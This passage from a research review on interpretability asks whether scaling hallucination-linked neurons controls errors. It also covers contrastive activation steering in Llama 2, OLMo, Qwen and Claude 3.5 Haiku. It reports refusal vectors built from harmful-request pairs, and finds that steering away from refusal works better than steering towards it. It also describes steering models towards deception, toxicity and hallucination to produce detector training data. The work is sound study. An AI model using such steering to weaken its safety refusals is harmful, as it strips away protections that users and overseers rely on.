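The experimenters may also have scaled too few neurons, or scaled them too weakly. Cavus and colleagues scaled at most nine neurons and never went above $\alpha = 2$, where the citation experiment also found only modest effects. But the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. In two models that Vaddi and Vaddi used for detection, the classifiers for trivia questions kept between 55 and 171 neurons, similar to the number in the lists for citation fields. If the lists Vaddi and Vaddi scaled were about as long, the difference must come from the strength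 of the scaling, the choice of neurons or the task.

Vaddi and Vaddi favour redundancy, proposing that many neurons share the tendency to hallucinate, so the few that the classifier picks can predict errors without controlling them. This could be true, and it fits the evidence that many neurons carry similar information. However, a null result is equally likely if the neurons have no influence, so it isn't evidence for redundancy over correlation alone.

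Backups that become active only after damage would explain why removing H-neurons has little effect, but not why tripling their activations also has little effect, because the original neurons are still present and contribute more. To explain both null results, either the selected neurons must contribute only a small part of a widely distributed effect, or later layers must counteract changes in either direction.

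### Telling redundancy from correlation

Scaling progressively larger groups of neurons can distinguish these explanations. Suppose a model gets a question wrong because 1,000 neurons each lower the margin of the right answer by 0.01, for a total of $c = 10$, while everything else raises it by $S = 8$. The margin is then −2. Removing ten of the neurons raises it only to −1.9, so the answer stays wrong. Removing 200 brings it to zero, and removing any more corrects the answer. If the neurons only correlate with the error and don't cause it, removing all 1,000 leaves the margin at −2.

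Amplification gives a second prediction. Suppose the same neurons oppose the right answer to another question, where $S = 13$ and the margin is 3. Tripling ten of them lowers the margin by 0.2, while tripling 150 brings it to zero. If the neurons are redundant, errors should therefore become rarer as an experimenter removes larger groups and more common as the experimenter amplifies larger groups. If both changes only increase errors, they are probably damaging the model in general. Each group would need a control group of random neurons that contributes as much to the residual stream, because changing a very large group will disturb a model whatever its neurons encode.

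No published test has done this for H-neurons, but some related experiments changed several components together. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) steered a model along directions linked to errors in its written reasoning. Steering along one direction changed at most 5% of the examples of one error type at any strength, while steering along eight changed 14 of 57, or 24.6% (95% interval 15% to 37%). The effect appeared mainly at high strengths and with directions taken from the probe's weights. Eight directions derived another way had much less effect. These results suggest that steering along a single direction can have no effect because it changes too little of a spread-out signal, although about 75% of the examples did not change even with eight directions.

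*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) uses a short list of neurons to detect when a model is about to misuse a tool such as a search engine. To correct the misuse, it computes a direction from a larger set of neurons by taking the difference between what the whole set adds to the residual stream in successful cases and in failed ones.

Changing larger groups of components can cause other problems. In the image study, one model had 30 components linked to hallucination, and weakening all of them lowered accuracy by 9 points, so the researchers weakened only the strongest. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* studied a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguished names the model knew from names it didn't (AUROC 0.814). Steering that feature alone did not make the model's refusals better match its knowledge. As the paper's title indicates, steering several features together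 can look successful when it is inducing hallucinations.

An experimenter could also measure the selected neurons' direct effect on the margin between the right and wrong answers. A large direct effect with a small total effect would suggest that later layers compensate. If the direct effect is close to zero, the neurons might still act through later layers. To check this, the experimenter could copy their activations from runs with wrong answers into runs with right ones. If that also changes nothing, even when the group includes all the neurons that carry the signal, the neurons are markers, and the null results can be explained without redundancy.

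## Adding steering vectors at rising strength

To scale neurons, an experimenter must first find the right ones. Steering avoids that search by adding a vector to the residual stream, regardless of which components normally write in that direction. The experimenter can then increase the strength until the behaviour changes or the text becomes incoherent.

### Making the vector

The usual recipe is contrastive activation addition, or CAA, which starts from pairs of texts that differ in the behaviour of interest. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, used requests such as "Can you help me steal money?", each with one answer that refuses and one that complies. The model reads both versions, and the experimenter records the residual stream at the last token. The steering vector for layer $l$ is the average difference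 over $N$ pairs,

$$v^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(l)}(x_i^+) - h^{(l)}(x_i^-)\right),$$

where $x_i^+$ shows the behaviour and $x_i^-$ its opposite. Averaging tends to cancel whatever is peculiar to one request and keep what the pairs have in common. In later runs the experimenter replaces the stream $h^{(l)}$ with $h^{(l)} + \beta v^{(l)}$. A negative $\beta$ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

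Averaging the differences from individual pairs produces a steering vector even if the pairs have little in common. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when these differences point in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average doesn't represent any of them well.

### Why a vector might succeed where scaled neurons fail

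Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 to the residual stream along the same direction, for a total of 10. Tripling the output of 30 of them adds 0.6, or 6% of the total, and the model may hardly react. Adding a steering vector of length 10 in that direction has the same immediate effect as doubling the output of all 1,000. Redundancy doesn't protect against this, because the vector is added on top of what the neurons already contribute.

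This would explain why steering can change a model when scaling a short list of neurons does not, though it is an inference rather than a measured result. It also can't be the full explanation, because Vankadaru and colleagues steered both along whole directions and through selected neurons, and neither reliably changed the models' accuracy.

One could test the inference in a model where steering works but scaling a few neurons fails, by amplifying larger and larger groups of neurons that write along the steering vector until together they shift the residual stream as far along it as the vector does. If the behaviour then changed by the same amount, and equally long shifts in other directions did little, the shared direction would be the likely reason. But if the vector works only at lengths that the neurons never reach together in ordinary use, steering would succeed mainly because it shifts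 the stream much further.

### How big the push is

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) measured this in one Qwen and one Llama model. Llama had to translate English words into Spanish after ten worked examples, and Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense. A shuffled version of each prompt paired the example words with the wrong answers, such as "dog" with "gato", so the model could no longer infer the task from them. The researchers then tried to restore the right answer by changing the residual stream at the last token.

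Their vector came from the outputs of attention heads that help with the task, averaged over 45 correct prompts. As a reference, they copied the activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled run at the chosen layer and every later one. The table covers changes made only at the chosen layer, and gives the gain in the right answer's margin as a fraction of the reference gain.

| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
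|---|---|---|
| Copying in the activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, shortened to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Four other directions of the same length | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

In Qwen, the steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical distance between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. In Llama, they were 26 times as long. By comparison, tripling the H-neurons in Mistral-7B probably changed each layer's output by less than a tenth. This difference in size might be enough to explain why steering works and tripling the H-neurons doesn't.

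Among the control vectors tested, only the intended direction worked in Llama. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions, including a vector for a different task, worked slightly better than the intended one, and even a random direction had some effect. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence of what a direction represents unless it is compared with control vectors of equal length. Shih and colleagues made this comparison on one task and one layer per model, which they chose because steering worked well there.

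### Llama 2 at three sizes

Ali and colleagues applied CAA to the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They added the refusal vector at one layer at a time, tried every layer, and measured how much the probability of choosing the refusing answer changed. The largest change over all the layers shrank with model size. They fitted it with

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x},$$

where $x$ is the parameter count, presumably in billions.

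Putting the three sizes into this formula gives changes of about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08. Nearly all the decline therefore occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the model with 70 billion was almost as easy to steer as the one with 13 billion. The curve adds nothing to the three measurements, because it has three adjustable numbers and can pass exactly through any three points that fall and then level off. It also can't hold for very small models, since it gives a change of about 2.5 as $x$ approaches zero and a probability can't change by more than 1.

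The experiment provides little evidence about strong steering. Ali and colleagues searched over layers but report no sweep over strengths. They found that steering at one strength had less effect in the larger models, but a stronger vector might still have worked on them. They also did not scale the vector's length to that of each model's residual stream.

In all three models, steering away from refusal had more effect than steering towards it. The researchers suggest that this is because safety training already makes the chat models refuse about as much as they can. If models of different sizes start at different distances from that limit, they will respond differently to steering even if they are equally redundant.

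### OLMo at two sizes

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They wanted examples of bad answers for training safety detectors, so they steered the models towards hallucination, sycophancy, toxicity and unfaithfulness to a given text. They made the vectors for each concept in four ways, which gave 16 combinations, and applied each combination in every layer at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. Each answer was up to 256 tokens long.

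The researchers used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to score how strongly each answer showed the target behaviour, which they call success. They used a separate scoring model to rate coherence and a third measure for variety of vocabulary. They rescaled all three scores and combined them into a measure of utility using a harmonic mean, which is low whenever any one score is low. The smaller of the two models had higher utility on average in 14 of the 16 combinations. Its advantage was statistically significant in eight, and the larger model was significantly better in two.

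Utility is a poor measure of robustness, however. For example, the vector might have little effect on one model, with a success of 0.2 and a coherence of 0.9, but steer another into incoherence, with a success of 0.9 and a coherence of 0.2. If we leave out variety for simplicity, the harmonic mean is 0.33 for both. A low score for the 32B model could therefore mean that the vector had little effect or that it made the output incoherent.

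The separate measures of success and coherence help somewhat. Average success alone was also lower in the 32B model, so it did show the target behaviours less. For hallucination, the larger model seems to have resisted both steering and the loss of coherence, since its coherence was also less strongly correlated with steering strength under all four methods. With plain CAA the correlation was −0.52, compared with −0.90 in the 7B model, and with the other three methods it was −0.10 to −0.18, compared with −0.33 to −0.54.

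For sycophancy, by contrast, success with plain CAA rose with strength more consistently in the larger model than in the smaller one (correlations of 0.48 and 0.20), and coherence fell more consistently (−0.73 and −0.43). These correlations measure how consistently a score changed with strength, not the size of the change, so we can't use them to judge how much coherence either model lost. A judge may also give incoherent text a low success score, which would make a broken model look resistant to steering.

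The two models also received different amounts of steering. The range of $\beta$ was the same, but the vectors and the streams they were added to had different lengths. The 32B model also received twice as many additions, because it has 64 layers and the smaller model has 32. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to this model family and describe earlier evidence on model size as contradictory.

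### Whether later layers drown the vector out

Larger models might change less under steering without being more redundant. Ali and colleagues compare the steering vector to a thought, and suspect that the extra computation a larger model does after the vector is added weakens its effect, but they did not test this.

The simplest version of the idea is that later layers dilute the added vector, which can happen even in a model with no redundant components. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector of length 10, and the later layers lengthen the stream to 100 without adding anything along the vector. The vector makes up a tenth of the final stream. If a deeper model's layers lengthen the stream to 200, the vector makes up a twentieth, and after normalisation it has about half as much direct influence on the scores.

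The Llama 2 results don't fit dilution very well. The three models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, and steering worked best about 40% of the way through, which leaves roughly 19, 24 and 48 layers after it. From the first model to the second, the number of remaining layers rises by only a quarter, yet the fitted effect falls by more than half. From the second to the third, the number doubles, but the effect hardly changes. If later computation were the main cause, we would expect the larger drop between the second and third models.

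The OLMo comparison is also some evidence against it. The smaller model still did better when the experimenters added the vector again in every layer, including the last ones, where little computation remains to weaken its effect.

More indirect evidence comes from Shih and colleagues, who added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. When they subtracted it soon afterwards, the task-specific effect disappeared. So the model does not quickly convert the vector into something that lasts without it, and the vector has to stay in the residual stream for many layers to have its effect. Extra layers could dilute the vector further, but they also give the model more opportunities to respond to it, so greater depth could either weaken or strengthen the effect.

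Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B would allow a cleaner test because they have the same number of layers and attention heads. An experimenter could steer both models at the same layer, using vectors with the same length relative to the residual stream, and measure each vector's share of the stream from there to the last layer. If the effect were smaller in the 1.4B model, extra layers could not be the reason.

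A larger model could also look harder to steer simply because it is more confident in its answers, with a wider margin between its top token and the alternatives. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B while it was writing and recorded how often the next token changed. Steering rarely replaced a token that the model had been very sure of beforehand.

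### What happens as strength rises

The experiments with the most detailed curves used models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from pirate speech to deception. They added each vector at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. For most behaviours, the score for the intended trait rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength, then fell. Coherence and relevance fell as strength increased, and approached zero at the highest strengths.

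Over all trials, steered answers averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance. When the researchers used a prompt to request the behaviour instead, the averages were about 88 and 80. The steered averages probably include many answers at strengths that nobody would choose in practice, so they exaggerate how much moderate steering reduces coherence and relevance.

The curves also depend on the vector. For a "vegan" persona, a vector made from more examples worked best at a higher strength, and quality also collapsed at a higher strength. The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a vector worked (the correlation was −0.045 across the 50 behaviours). If one model's vector is cleaner than another's, an experimenter could easily mistake the effect of the vector for a difference in the models' robustness.

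In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in Qwen-2.5-7B. As strength rose, the target concept usually became clearer, but beyond some point the model followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently. Moderate strengths gave the best balance. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods with prompting in two models, and no steering method had a better trade-off between effect and side effects in either model. The side effects included less relevant answers and less fluent text.

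These results agree with the theory of steering strength in one respect, since there is usually a range in which the behaviour changes before the language fails. Deshpande and colleagues also steered the 7B OLMo model towards hallucination with plain CAA, trained detectors on the steered text, and tested how well they recognised hallucinated answers in a separate test set. At a steering strength of 0.4 the AUROC was 0.99, at 0.6 it was 0.94, and at 0.7 it was only 0.65. Between 0.6 and 0.7, the steered text apparently stopped resembling hallucinated answers. The other three methods produced no such drop within the tested range.

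Average curves don't show how much prompts differ in their response. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, every method of making the vectors raised the average margin of the intended answer, yet the margin fell for 29% to 43% of individual examples, and for about half on the datasets that responded least. In the threshold model, $c$ has the opposite sign for these prompts, so a stronger push moves the answer further from the intended one. If half of a model's answers move one way and half the other, its average curve can be nearly flat even though the model isn't resisting the vector.

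### More strength or more layers

Raising the strength and steering more layers both intensify an intervention. Kang and Kim compared the two, though they scaled attention instead of adding a vector. They multiplied the keys of the instruction in a prompt, the vectors that attention heads use to determine how relevant each token is, and measured how far the model's internal activations shifted.

With the layers fixed, raising the scaling factor soon stopped making a difference. Attention weights add up to one, so once a head attends almost entirely to a few tokens, a larger factor can't increase their share. Steering more layers produced a steady increase. Kang and Kim measured activations, not behaviour, and steering vectors saturate because of normalisation rather than this limit on attention weights. Still, the result suggests that a model isn't necessarily robust just because its response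 levels off at one layer.

It also makes values of $\beta$ hard to compare between experiments. When Deshpande and colleagues steered OLMo 7B towards unfaithfulness with vectors of length 1, they got the most useful training text at a strength of 0.7 if they steered every layer and 9 if they steered only layer 6. Detectors trained on the two sets of text performed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.692. A single layer is a smaller part of a deeper model, so steering one layer at a time in the Llama 2 experiment may have made the 70B model more resistant.

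### Features for familiar names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a mechanism through which steering can make a model fluent and wrong. The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin, a made-up person, plays. It replied that it could find no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered basketball.

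They traced the difference to a few groups of features, which are internal signals that a separate network had learned to identify. One group represents being unable to answer and is active by default in ordinary conversation. When the model recognises a name, features for known entities suppress this group, and the model answers. An unfamiliar name doesn't activate the known-entity features, so the first group stays active and the model declines.

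The researchers then turned on the known-entity features while the model read the question about Batkin, and it answered fairly consistently that he plays chess. The intervention removed the model's reason to decline, but there was no fact to recall, so the model made up a plausible answer. The same should happen with real people a model knows nothing about.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) reports similar directions in small Gemma 2 models. Some were active for films, cities, songs and athletes known to the model, and others for unknown ones. Adding the direction for unknown entities made the chat model decline to answer almost every question, even about famous people. Adding the direction for known entities made it decline less often and invent details about unknown ones. The directions came from the base model, before it was trained as a chat assistant,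 which suggests that the later training used an existing signal.

In the threshold model, steering towards familiarity reduces the margin between declining and answering, and the language model answers once that margin is gone. Redundant copies of the signal that a name is unfamiliar could delay this but not prevent it. The language model may stay fluent, because this process need not damage its grammar. The mechanism also fits the null results on factual accuracy, since replacing a refusal with an invented answer does not remove a correct one.

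Later tests are fewer and less clear. Bas and Novak amplified a trait they called hallucination by more than 60 points compared with prompting, one of the largest gains among their 50 behaviours. But they made the vector from prompts that elicit made-up answers and had a language model score the result, so they did not test whether the vector acts through familiarity. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports a familiarity feature in Qwen3.6-27B, but steering it alone failed to bring the model's refusals into line with its knowledge.

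Xu and colleagues give a more general reason to expect such steering to make a model invent answers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a vector made from average differences raised the score for broad personality targets such as autonomy from 0.4 to 2.8 out of 4, but the score stayed below 0.1 for targets that required a particular word or phrase. Bas and Novak similarly found that steering did much worse than prompting when a persona depended on facts, as with Marie Curie. Both results suggest that it is much easier for a steering vector to make a model more willing to answer than to give it the right answer.
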